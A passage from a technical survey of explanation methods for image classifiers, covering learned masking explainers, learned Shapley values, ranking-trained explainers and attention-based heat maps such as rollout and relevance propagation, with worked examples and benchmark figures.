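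Two details of the training matter for faithfulness. When Dabkowski and Gal gave the network only correct classes during training, it ignored the class and masked the dominant object in every image. They therefore gave it a wrong class 30% of the time and penalised any bright area in the resulting mask. They also filled the hidden regions with a strong blur of the photograph half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, which makes the filler harder for the network to predict and therefore harder to exploit.

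They trained a separate masking network for each of three classifiers. The masks for AlexNet, the weakest of the three, were larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which suggests that AlexNet needs more evidence. Because all three masking networks start from the same frozen features, the difference must come from training against different classifiers, or from chance. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which is harder to interpret because the two classifiers may use the same regions, or the shared features may favour the same objects whichever classifier is being explained.

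Dabkowski and Gal were aware of this problem and trained a masking network from random starting weights on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel images. A person could still easily recognise the objects in the resulting masks. They took this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on a pre-trained network that might add its own biases. The result is fairly good evidence that the classifier's outputs can teach a network where objects are. It doesn't show whether the ImageNet masks carry biases from their ResNet-50, and the paper leaves the masking network's own biases for future work.

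### Labels instead of predictions

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, used a network designed for outlining objects, but trained it from scratch to avoid bringing in knowledge from an outlining dataset. It outputs one mask per class at the full 224 × 224 pixel resolution. The classifiers it explains, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained to identify every kind of object in photographs from VOC-2007 and COCO-2014, where one image may contain a person, a car and a dog.

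Training merges the masks of all the classes present into a single mask m by taking the highest value at each pixel. The loss then has four parts:

- The classifier must still give the right answer for every class, present or absent, when it receives only the region in m.
- When it receives only the region outside m, its output must be as uninformative as possible, with the probabilities spread evenly over the classes.
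- The masks must be small, but each present class has a minimum and a maximum area within which its size costs nothing under the area limits.
- The masks must be smooth.

The second requirement is stricter than the one in Dabkowski and Gal's loss. If the classifier confidently predicts "sofa" from the region outside a dog mask, its confidence in "dog" is low, which satisfies their requirement. Stalder and colleagues penalise any confident prediction from that region.

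"Present" here means labelled as present in the dataset, whatever the classifier predicted. Stalder and colleagues chose labels partly to get maps for objects that the classifier misses, and they assume a classifier that makes very few mistakes on its training images. That assumption fails on new images. VGG-16 found only 63.9% of the labelled objects in the VOC test set, and its average probability for "bottle" on test photographs containing a bottle was 20.57%. An explainer trained on labels may still mark the bottles that the classifier missed, which may be good detection but doesn't explain the classifier's answer. In the rare cases where their explainer's strongest mask was not for the classifier's top class, Stalder and colleagues suggest that the explainer might have learned to detect the objects better than the classifier.

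Some of their examples, however, suggest that the explainer does reflect the classifier's behavior. In one photograph without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%, and the explainer produced a strong bottle mask. The explainer had evidently learned something about what the classifier mistakes for bottles. The masks for "train" also included the tracks, as did those of every other method in the comparison, which suggests that the classifier uses the tracks.

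The masks separate classes well. On test images containing a cat, VGG-16's average probability for "cat" was 72.78% with nothing hidden, 60.55% with the cat mask applied, and 6.33% with the dog mask. For Grad-CAM, the last two figures were 43.74% and 8.99%. Stalder and colleagues also retrained their network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. With the resulting masks, the probability was 72.62% for the cat mask and 59.21% for the dog mask, so these masks were hardly class-specific. However, they had to adapt that loss to images with several labels, and the original might do better on the task it was designed for.

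They also compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On VOC with VGG-16, the masks reached 74.60% pixel accuracy and Grad-CAM reached 70.53%, but an empty mask gets 66.29%. They concede that a map should cover only what the classifier used, which may be an animal's face and not its body. The explainer's advantage in speed is clearer. It produced masks for 210 photographs in 8 seconds, while RISE took an hour and a quarter, although training the explainer had taken up to 12 hours.

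### P-TAME and its borrowed features

P-TAME takes T-TAME's module and gives it the features of a different network. Ntrougkas and colleagues call this second network the auxiliary classifier. It is a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and then frozen. A photograph goes through the following steps in training:

1. The explained classifier processes the whole photograph and outputs its predicted class.
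2. The auxiliary ResNet-18 processes the same photograph. The module takes the output of each of its four stages: 64 feature maps of 56 × 56 cells, 128 of 28 × 28, 256 of 14 × 14 and 512 of 7 × 7.
3. The module combines these 960 feature maps into 1,000 maps of 56 × 56 cells, one for each class.
4. The map for the predicted class masks the photograph, the explained classifier scores the result, and the gradient of a loss with T-TAME's three terms passes back through that classifier to the module.

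Training does not use the auxiliary classifier's own prediction for the photograph. If the explained classifier outputs "soup bowl" and ResNet-18 would output "espresso", the module learns to preserve "soup bowl".

The module has about 1.3 million weights, calculated the same way as the 9.1 million for T-TAME on ResNet-50. Its size and shape are the same for every classifier, so Ntrougkas and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 without an adapter for the transformer. Because the loss has no inverted mask, P-TAME, like T-TAME, is trained to highlight sufficient regions and can leave out the second dog.

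Training P-TAME takes one pass through ImageNet, and further passes brought no improvement. Choosing the loss weights takes more computation, because it requires 20 trials of one training pass each. The weights come from the trial whose maps best rank regions on 2,000 validation images, according to two measures. MoRF removes the most relevant regions first and records how often the prediction stays the same, so lower is better. LeRF removes the least relevant regions first, so higher is better. The loss weights are therefore already tuned to these two measures, though on different images from the final test.

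Ntrougkas and colleagues then explained the same ResNet-50 with several auxiliary classifiers. Two of these, MobileNetV3 and MnasNet, are compact networks that need little computation. A third is a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes and 1% of the images. The last uses ResNet-50's own features, which turns P-TAME back into T-TAME. The figures are percentages except in the last two columns.

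| Source of features | Average Drop, 100% | Average Drop, 50% | Average Drop, 15% | MoRF | LeRF | Cells in map | Billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8.35 | 28.95 | 77.53 | 26.13 | 71.27 | 3,136 | 46.42 |
| MobileNetV3 | 11.15 | 36.59 | 79.81 | 24.28 | 69.13 | 49 | 24.97 |
| MnasNet | 14.11 | 43.24 | 83.83 | 26.77 | 66.76 | 49 | 26.89 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes | 9.13 | 36.55 | 84.27 | 28.32 | 64.53 | 3,136 | 46.42 |
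| ResNet-50 itself | 7.81 | 27.88 | 78.58 | 24.61 | 68.89 | 784 | 104.89 |

ResNet-18's features do nearly as well as ResNet-50's own, with less than half the computation. The compact networks do worse on Average Drop, but their maps have only 7 × 7 cells, so they differ in more than feature quality. The paper argues that coarse maps have an advantage on MoRF and LeRF because 49 regions are easier to rank correctly than 3,136. That may explain MobileNetV3's good MoRF score.

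As with T-TAME, the enlarged grid looks more detailed than it is, because only 64 of the 960 feature maps have separate information for each of the 3,136 cells.

The ten-class network is the most useful comparison because it has the same architecture and resolution as the standard one and differs only in what it learned. Its Average Drop at the 100% setting is only slightly worse, at 9.13% instead of 8.35%, so a network trained to distinguish ten classes can supply features for maps of a thousand. But LeRF falls from 71.27% to 64.53%, and Average Drop at 50% rises to 36.55%. Ntrougkas and colleagues conclude that the best results require an auxiliary classifier trained on the explained classifier's original data, which they list as a limitation.

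### Learning Shapley values

A mask value of 0.5 has no fixed meaning in any of these methods. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, give each region's number a definition. Reveal the regions of an image one at a time in random order, and note how much the classifier's confidence changes when region i appears. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all possible orders. With n regions, and v(S) for the confidence when only the regions in the set S are visible,

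φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i.

We can divide the rugby photograph into players, pitch and ball. The confidence in "rugby ball" might be 0 with nothing visible, 0.6 with only the players, 0.3 with only the pitch and 0 with only the ball. It might be 0.7 with players and pitch, 0.6 with players and ball, 0.5 with pitch and ball, and 0.9 with everything. Revealing the ball would then add 0.2 to the confidence if the pitch is already visible and nothing otherwise.

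| Order of appearance | Players add | Pitch adds | Ball adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players, pitch, ball | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Players, ball, pitch | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pitch, players, ball | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pitch, ball, players | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ball, players, pitch | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ball, pitch, players | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The values add up to 0.9, the confidence in the full image. The ball and the pitch contribute 0.2 only when they appear together, and each is credited with half of it. The split is fair, but the individual values no longer show that the ball contributes nothing without the pitch.

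Calculating Shapley values exactly for a grid of 196 patches would require the classifier's output for 2¹⁹⁶ combinations, about 10⁵⁹. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains an explainer to estimate the values in a single pass, without computing any true Shapley values as training targets. It uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted least squares problem. The error for each partial combination of regions is the difference between the sum of the visible regions' values and the classifier's actual confidence. Among all sets of values that add up to 0.9, the Shapley values give the smallest weighted sum of squared errors.

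With three regions, all six partial combinations have equal weight. The values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 differ from four of the six confidences by 0.1 and match the other two, so the total squared error is 0.04. A guess of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.08. Training can therefore draw random combinations, run the classifier on each and gradually reduce the error. In experiments on tables and images, *FastSHAP* reports accurate estimates, computed orders of magnitude faster than by methods that start afresh for each input. ViT Shapley, by Covert and colleagues, applies learned Shapley values to vision transformers.

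The Shapley value is defined exactly, but it is computed from the classifier's confidences on mostly hidden images, so it may change with the filler used for the hidden parts. The starting point of 0 is also an idealisation, because the classifiers that Stalder and colleagues trained gave fairly high scores to every class when the image was completely black.

### Learning the order of importance

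*Learn to Rank*, from 2026, trains its explainer, called AHA, directly on two masking tests. Deletion removes regions from most to least important and averages the classifier's confidence after each removal, so a good order gives a low average. Insertion adds regions to a blank image in the same order, so a good order gives a high average. For the rugby photograph, removing the players, then the pitch, then the ball leaves confidences of 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.17. Adding them in that order gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.73. None of the five other orders does better on either test.

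Ordinary training can't optimise an order, because a slight change to the map usually leaves the order and both scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The scores jump only when regions swap places. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking during training, which can split a region across several places. It compares each region's value with evenly spaced target values for first place, second place and so on, adds some random noise, and rescales the results until the shares add up to 1 for each region and for each place. The pitch might then be 70% in second place and 30% in third. It is partly faded at the second step of deletion, and a small change in its map value slightly changes the fading, which provides a usable gradient.

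During training, AHA ranks blocks of pixels, partly to save computation and partly because ranking single pixels would let the explainer exploit weaknesses in the classifier. The grid is randomly shifted and varies randomly from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 blocks, and training uses only 16 steps of the deletion and insertion sequences. Once trained, the explainer outputs a value for every pixel. To improve the map for one image, a user can train the decoder on it for a few more steps, though this requires running the classifier.

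*Learn to Rank* tests AHA on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaging over black, grey and blurred fills. The results are for the class that a ViT-B/16 classifier predicts. TIS scores a transformer's answers with some of its tokens removed, and MDA searches for the best order for each image separately.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus Deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
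| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.2124 | 0.014 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 0.4556 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.4961 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.4731 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three extra steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.5271 | 0.547 |

AHA comes second to TIS without the extra steps and first with them. AHA was trained on these measures, so its good scores are partly expected. A check with ROAD, which fills the removed regions differently, is more informative. On 5,000 images, AHA without the extra steps had a MoRF of 0.160 and a LeRF of 0.715, against 0.169 and 0.712 for TIS, so it keeps a slight advantage under a different test. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, AHA did much better than Grad-CAM on Deletion (0.1741 against 0.2748) but worse on Insertion (0.5911 against 0.6267).

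### Whose evidence the map shows

P-TAME explains ResNet-50 with features from ResNet-18, and AHA explains its classifiers with features from DINOv3. Suppose a photograph shows a ball on grass. If ResNet-18 responds strongly to the ball but ResNet-50's prediction depends on the grass, the map may highlight the ball. Ntrougkas and colleagues reply that an auxiliary classifier such as ResNet-18 only has to supply varied, well-structured features, and that the trained module is meant to reflect how the explained classifier reaches its prediction.

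The training procedure supports much of this. If a mask that keeps only the ball fails to preserve ResNet-50's answer, the loss rises, and the optimiser reduces the weight on ball features. But the module can only highlight what the auxiliary features distinguish. If ResNet-50 recognised a class by a faint watermark that left no trace in ResNet-18's features, no choice of weights could make the map highlight it. The module also applies the same weights to every image. It learns what usually preserves the answer for a class, so when the classifier predicts "rugby ball" for an unusual reason, the map may show the usual one. Dabkowski and Gal consider it a strength that a trained network captures the classifier's general behaviour. This does help in finding a habitual bias, but it is a weakness when explaining a single strange mistake.

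The experiment with ten classes shows that the maps depend to some extent on the auxiliary classifier, because the maps for the same ResNet-50 got worse when only the auxiliary network's training changed. That is compatible with the reply, since poorer features may allow only a poorer estimate of the right regions. Ntrougkas and colleagues also show two photographs for which all the auxiliary classifiers produced broadly similar maps, but two are too few to settle the question. Their randomization test of P-TAME doesn't settle it either, because randomizing the classifier can't change a fixed explainer's map for a given class.

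*Learn to Rank* measures this more directly. On correctly classified images, an AHA explainer trained for ViT-B/16 reached an Insertion-minus-Deletion score of 0.715 on that classifier, while one trained for ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into larger patches, reached 0.650. On ViT-B/32, its own explainer scored 0.723 and the ViT-B/16 explainer scored 0.683. The paper treats this as useful transfer between classifiers that rely on similar evidence, and that may well be the reason. But an explainer trained for the wrong classifier also beat MDA, which scored 0.624 after optimising its maps against the right one. Evidently a map can score high on these tests while containing little that is specific to the classifier.

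In another experiment, *Learn to Rank* planted a cue by continuing to train a ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses. The altered classifier then got 100% of sunglasses images with the circle right. An AHA explainer trained on the original classifier highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Its map shifted towards the circle as it was trained for up to five more steps against the altered classifier. The first map was bound to miss the circle because the explainer had no information about the change. Only the decoder changed during the extra training, so DINOv3's frozen features must already have contained enough information to locate the circle, even though they did not come from the classifier.

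Activation-matching masks, proposed in 2025, must preserve the classifier's internal activations as well as its answer. This rules out masks that produce the same answer through different internal computations, but it gives up the advantage of treating the classifier as a black box.

A fairer test of the borrowed features would train two explainers from the start with the same auxiliary network, one for a classifier that uses the white circle and one for a classifier that doesn't. If the module reflects how the explained classifier makes its decisions, the circle should be bright in the first explainer's maps and dark in the second's, without extra steps. Several training runs for each classifier would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The reverse experiment would keep the classifier fixed and replace the auxiliary network with another of the same resolution, which should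 leave the maps nearly unchanged. Photographs where the two networks rely on different regions would be the most informative, because on an ordinary picture of a dog in the middle of a lawn, maps of the two networks' evidence would probably look similar.

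## Attention that is part of the classifier

Some classifiers compute attention weights for regions of the image as they classify it. Displaying these weights as a map doesn't require training a second network, whereas an explainer has to estimate from outside the classifier which regions it used. The weights are part of the classifier's computation, but a region can have a large weight without mattering to the answer.

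### A branch that reweights the features

*Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) splits a convolutional classifier in two and adds an attention branch at the split. The first part turns the photograph into feature maps, from which the attention branch computes a single map M with values between 0 and 1. M reweights the feature maps, and the second part, called the perception branch, uses the reweighted maps to compute the class scores.

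The attention branch is close to class activation mapping. On ImageNet it produces 1,000 grids, one per class, and the average of each grid gives that class's score, so the branch is a small classifier in its own right. A 1 × 1 convolution then merges the 1,000 grids into one, and a sigmoid turns the result into M. At every cell, the network multiplies each feature map g by 1 + M:

g′ = (1 + M) · g

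Training minimizes the plain sum of two cross-entropy losses, both measured against the true label:

Loss = L_attention + L_perception

The first term makes the branch's grids useful for distinguishing classes. The second trains the whole network, including M, to classify correctly. Neither term penalizes a large map, so the loss doesn't train the branch to darken a region just because it isn't needed.

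The factor 1 + M also lets regions that are black in the heat map affect the answer. A feature value of 3 rises to 6 where M is 1 but stays at 3 where M is 0, so a black region reaches the perception branch at its original strength and can decide the answer if its features are strong enough. Fukui and colleagues also tried multiplying by M alone, which would make the map a better explanation because it would remove the black regions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an error rate of 24.14% without the attention branch, 23.28% with M and 22.82% with 1 + M. They chose 1 + M, which was more accurate on four of the five networks they tried.

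The network produces only one map per image, whatever the class. For a photograph with a seat belt and an Australian terrier, the map highlights both objects, which Fukui and colleagues consider an improvement over Grad-CAM and class activation mapping. But a person looking at the map can't tell which object led to the predicted class. A version for recognising 40 facial attributes, however, produces a separate map for each attribute.

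The branch improves accuracy. On ImageNet it lowered the error rate of ResNet-152 from 22.19% to 21.37%, and that of a VGG-16 with batch normalization from 26.24% to 25.55%, whereas refitting the same VGG for class activation mapping raised its error rate to 27.42%. Producing the map adds almost no computation once the network is running. Because the network uses the map to classify the image, changing the map can change the prediction. Iwayoshi, Adachi and colleagues note that such a network may misrecognise an image if its map misses the object, and that people can correct maps by hand and use them to fine-tune the network.

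This approach requires training a different classifier, in this case for 90 passes through ImageNet. Fukui and colleagues compared their maps with Grad-CAM only by eye, and the comparison is also weaker because their Grad-CAM maps explain an ordinary ResNet-152. Where the two maps differ, the two classifiers may have used different regions. *LFI-CAM* (2021) describes a later design with the same two branches, in which the attention branch learns how important each feature map is.

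### Self-attention with three tokens

A vision transformer needs no added branch, since it computes attention weights in every layer. Each token is multiplied by three learned matrices to give three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these lists for all tokens gives the tables Q, K and V, and the output of one attention head is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which determines how strongly one token draws on another. The softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values for each token.

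In a small example, a rugby photograph is cut into two patches, players and pitch, and a class token is added. With d = 4, the class token's query has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1, and the softmax gives 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. For simplicity, only one number in each value affects the score for "rugby ball".

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
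|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Players | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Pitch | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 |

A heat map of the attention weights would show the players almost three times as bright as the pitch, yet the pitch supplies 88% of what the class token receives for "rugby ball". *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, notes that in real transformers, too, a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

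### Whether attention explains

Researchers on language models argued about this before vision transformers existed. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* opened the dispute in 2019. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) summarises their argument as being that shuffling the attention weights often leaves a model's prediction unchanged. Serrano and Smith also found in 2019 that the weights don't necessarily correspond to the relative importance of the input tokens.

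The three-token example shows how both can happen. If players and pitch each had a value of 0.8, swapping their weights would leave the output at 0.73, and we couldn't tell from the weights which patch was more important. With the values in the table, the same swap raises the output from 0.55 to 1.36. So the shuffling result depends on how similar the values are, and the same model can pass the test on one input and fail it on another.

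Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention in a reply, also in 2019. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) cites them for the view that attention can offer plausible and meaningful interpretations, even though it is wrong to equate it with explanation. Ayyar and colleagues cite them for the importance of plausibility alongside faithfulness, and describe Bibal and colleagues' later position (2022) that attention can be *an* explanation, though it may not be *the* explanation.

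Much of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. The defenders are right that the model used its original weights, even if a different set would have given the same output. But anyone who displays attention as a heat map is making the stronger claim that brighter regions mattered more. The critics' results count against that claim, even when the map looks plausible.

These experiments were all on text, but the formula is the same in a vision transformer, so the argument about similar values still applies. It may even be stronger for images, because a photograph of a match may have a hundred nearly identical patches of grass, while a sentence has few interchangeable words. Moving attention from one patch of grass to another should hardly matter. How often shuffling changes the answer depends on the model and the data, so it would have to be measured again on image classifiers.

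### Attention rollout

Each layer also mixes information between tokens, so attention to the players' tokens in later layers is partly attention to the pitch. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention weights back to the original input.

In each layer, a skip connection adds the tokens' old contents to the output of self-attention. If W is the attention matrix, averaged over the heads, and x is the table of tokens, then approximately

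new x = x + Wx = (W + I) x

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes every row add up to 1 again, which gives A = 0.5W + 0.5I. Applying the layers one after another amounts to multiplying their matrices:

Rollout = A_last · … · A₂ · A₁

The map is the class token's row without its first entry. Some papers omit the factor of 0.5, which changes the map's scale but not its pattern.

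Let the three-token photograph pass through two layers, with the weights from the table above in the second. Suppose that A₁ is as follows.

| Token after layer 1 | From class token | From players | From pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Players | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pitch | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Including the skip connection changes the class token's attention weights in the second layer from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.545, 0.335 and 0.12. The pitch then gets 0.545 × 0.2 + 0.335 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.35, and the players get 0.32 by the same calculation. The second layer's original weight on the players was almost three times its weight on the pitch, but rollout gives the pitch a slightly higher score because the players' token already contained so much information from the pitch.

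Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on text. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's plain attention. On a larger sentiment classifier, with gradients as the measure of importance, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09. They advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

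They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. It did about as well or slightly better, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, a serious obstacle with 197 tokens.

Rollout drops the matrices that produce the values and the head's output, although a real layer multiplies Wx by them before adding it. Changing the pitch's value from 2 to 0 in the last layer of the example would remove nearly all its direct contribution there, but the rollout map would stay the same. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward network that processes each token after self-attention. Retraining the last feed-forward network and the output layer could give the classifier entirely different answers without changing the map, because every attention weight comes earlier in the computation. For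 the same reason, the map is identical for "rugby ball" and "jersey".

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adds that rollout counts evidence against a class in the same way as evidence for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly defines "influence" in a rollout map as propagation through attention, not exactly how the tokens' contents change.

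*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout reflects how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient-based methods do, because it uses matrices that the classifier itself computes. That's true of the routing, but routing only partly determines the classifier's score.

### Bringing the class back in

One fix is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. In the three-token example, this gradient is the token's value, 0.1 for the players and 2 for the pitch, so the products are 0.07 and 0.48, which are the true contributions. If the gradients for the class "jersey" were 3 for the players and 0 for the pitch, the same attention weights would give 2.0 and 0. The gradient accounts for both the values and the class. In a deep network it also reflects the later feed-forward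 layers, though only approximately, as in Grad-CAM.

Chefer and colleagues combine the gradient with relevance instead of the raw attention weight. They compute relevance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the class score and, at each layer, splits a neuron's relevance among its inputs. The relevance in every layer adds up to the same score, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. In layers with learned weights, Chefer and colleagues count only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron, they receive 60%, 40% and none of its relevance.

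Sharing relevance in proportion to each input's contribution causes problems at skip connections and in attention. Suppose a skip connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, and the output has a relevance of 1. The inputs' shares would be 100 and −99, which add up correctly but would far outweigh all other relevance after a few layers. When attention multiplies a table of weights by a table of values, the shares no longer add up. Both factors are fully responsible for the product, so each would get the whole relevance and the total would double. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares by their absolute size. The skip connection's two inputs then get 0.503 and 0.497, and the total stays at 1.

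For each layer b, with gradients ∇A and relevance R for the attention weights, the matrix is

Ā_b = I + average over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. Multiplying these matrices across layers, as in rollout, gives the map. It is class-specific because both ∇A and R start from the chosen class's score. But the last step still assumes, like rollout, that information passes between layers in a linear way. The feed-forward layers affect the entries of the matrices, not the way the matrices combine.

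AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, does without that last step and carries relevance all the way back to the input. Ayyar and colleagues describe its main addition as new rules for matrix multiplication and for other operations that earlier methods didn't handle. This filled a real gap, since early versions of relevance propagation for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks. In an efficient form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) sets out, the calculation takes a single backward pass with altered gradient rules at the non-linear, attention and normalization layers:

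R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

Here x is the input, z is the score of the class to be explained, and ∇̃z is the altered gradient. Using another class's score as z gives a different map.

AttnLRP accounts for much more of the network than rollout does, but its map depends on the rules chosen for dividing relevance. Splitting 1 into 0.6 and 0.4 preserves the total, but so does splitting it in half. Preserving the total therefore doesn't show that the shares are right, and masking tests are needed to check them.

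AttnLRP and rollout also work with few transformer designs. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) could apply them to only one of the seven designs in its benchmark, the plain ViT-B/16, whose class token attends to the whole image. Other designs restrict attention to windows or mix it with convolutions.

### Filtering the heads

Ayyar and colleagues went back to attention weights and tried to remove the noise. Their method, RFEM, multiplies the attention matrices across layers like rollout, but separately for each of the 12 heads, because averaging can drown a distinctive head among flat ones. In each head's result it keeps only entries that exceed

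μ + Kσ

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and K is a setting. Entries of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so with K = 1 only the last one survives. RFEM sets the survivors to 1 and everything else to 0, multiplies each head's result by its largest original value, and adds up the heads. A variant called RFEM-Class first multiplies every attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class.

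Keeping the heads apart creates a new problem. RFEM multiplies each head by the head with the same number in the next layer, but the two have only that number in common. The network mixes the outputs of all heads after each layer, and Abnar and Zuidema had already pointed out that this complicates the analysis of single heads. Renumbering the heads in one layer, along with the weights that process their outputs, would leave the classifier's answers unchanged but would generally change RFEM's map.

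The filtering rests on the assumption that rare, strong weights are the informative ones. RFEM without gradients uses nothing from the output layer to check this. Ayyar and colleagues report that their maps are closer than most other methods' maps to records of where people looked, which is evidence of plausibility. In their masking test of faithfulness on ImageNet, RFEM-Class came second to AttnLRP.

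Speed is a clear advantage. On a base-size vision transformer, rollout took 0.011 seconds per image, RFEM 0.012 and RFEM-Class 0.030, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP and 0.182 for the method of Chefer and colleagues.

### Deciding from the masked image

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, force the classifier to decide from the highlighted region. A mask generator looks at the photograph x and outputs a mask M, and the classifier, a ResNet-18, receives

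M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ N

N is random noise with the photograph's own mean and standard deviation, which is meant to disturb the classifier less than black filling would. The classifier also scores the unmasked photograph, so each image gets two answers. Generator and classifier train together on five losses with equal weights:

- cross-entropy for the masked image
- cross-entropy for the unmasked image
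- a sparsity term that pushes the mask's values towards a target distribution, with most values near 0 or 1
- a smoothness term
- a consistency term that keeps the classifier's internal features similar for both versions of the image

The sparsity term plays the same role here as the area term in TAME. When Formby and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-100, the masks turned almost uniformly white. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 70.22% of images correctly, while theirs classified 69.76% correctly without the mask and 68.02% with it. Accuracy dropped more on CIFAR-100, from 75.47% to 67.04% for masked images. When they replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet objects with unrelated scenery, the masked classifier was more accurate than the ordinary one (59.97% against 57.23%).

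This links the map to the answer more strongly than the Attention Branch Network, because a fully masked region is replaced by noise and can't reach the classifier. The link is weaker for intermediate mask values. At M = 0.5, half the signal remains, and a person could probably still recognise most objects. The target distribution has an average of 0.29, but the masks averaged about 0.5 on 500 ImageNet photographs, presumably because the other losses pulled them towards keeping more. The generator also sees the whole photograph, so the shape of its mask may give the classifier information that isn't in the visible pixels.

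Formby and colleagues claim only that the visible region was sufficient for the masked prediction, and they say that the mask is not a complete account of what the model used. If the masked and unmasked predictions differ, something outside the region contributed to the unmasked one. If they agree, the unmasked prediction may still have used other evidence, such as the second dog in a picture of two. The sparsity target can also fail to isolate the relevant region. On abdominal ultrasound scans, hiding the black border around the picture largely satisfied the target, and the masks often just kept the middle of the scan.

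### Transferring the ability to explain

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-explaining transformer that starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. An output layer made from the text descriptions of the classes converts the class token into class scores, as usual. The same layer also converts each of the 49 patch tokens into a score per class, and these scores, not attention weights, form the map.

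The model learns to classify images and produce maps at the same time. The training targets for the maps are Shapley values, which the post hoc method Kernel SHAP estimated from 500 masked versions of each ImageNet photograph. The trained model outputs its classification and map in one run. But the patch scores don't feed into the class scores, so the map isn't used in the classification, unlike the map in an Attention Branch Network.

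Making those targets is expensive, and Yoshikawa and colleagues wanted to do it only once. They trained two models on ImageNet, one with the explanation targets and one without, and subtracted the second model's weights from the first's. They call the difference the explainability vector. Adding 0.7 times this vector to a CLIP classifier for, say, traffic signs gives it the ability to produce maps without any further training:

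new weights = traffic-sign weights + 0.7 × (self-explaining weights − ordinary weights)

The addition works only because all the models start from the same CLIP weights and keep the text-based output layer fixed.

Average accuracy across ten datasets hardly changed, going from 0.890 to 0.886. Yoshikawa and colleagues compared each map's ten highest patches with the ten highest according to Kernel SHAP. The overlap, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either, rose from 0.076 to 0.279, which is about four shared patches out of ten. Two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same classifier overlapped by only 0.211, so the targets are noisy, and the trained maps may average some of that noise out. In masking tests on the altered classifiers, the maps did at least as well as Kernel SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and beat random maps in all 40.

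A control experiment makes these results harder to interpret. Yoshikawa and colleagues retrained the vector with each photograph paired with another photograph's target map. The retrained vector still achieved 96% of the original improvement in rank correlation and 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch. Most of the agreement in ranking therefore comes from learning where important patches generally lie, perhaps near the middle of the picture. Finding the top patch depends much more on training with each photograph's own map.

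## What the training objective can and cannot guarantee

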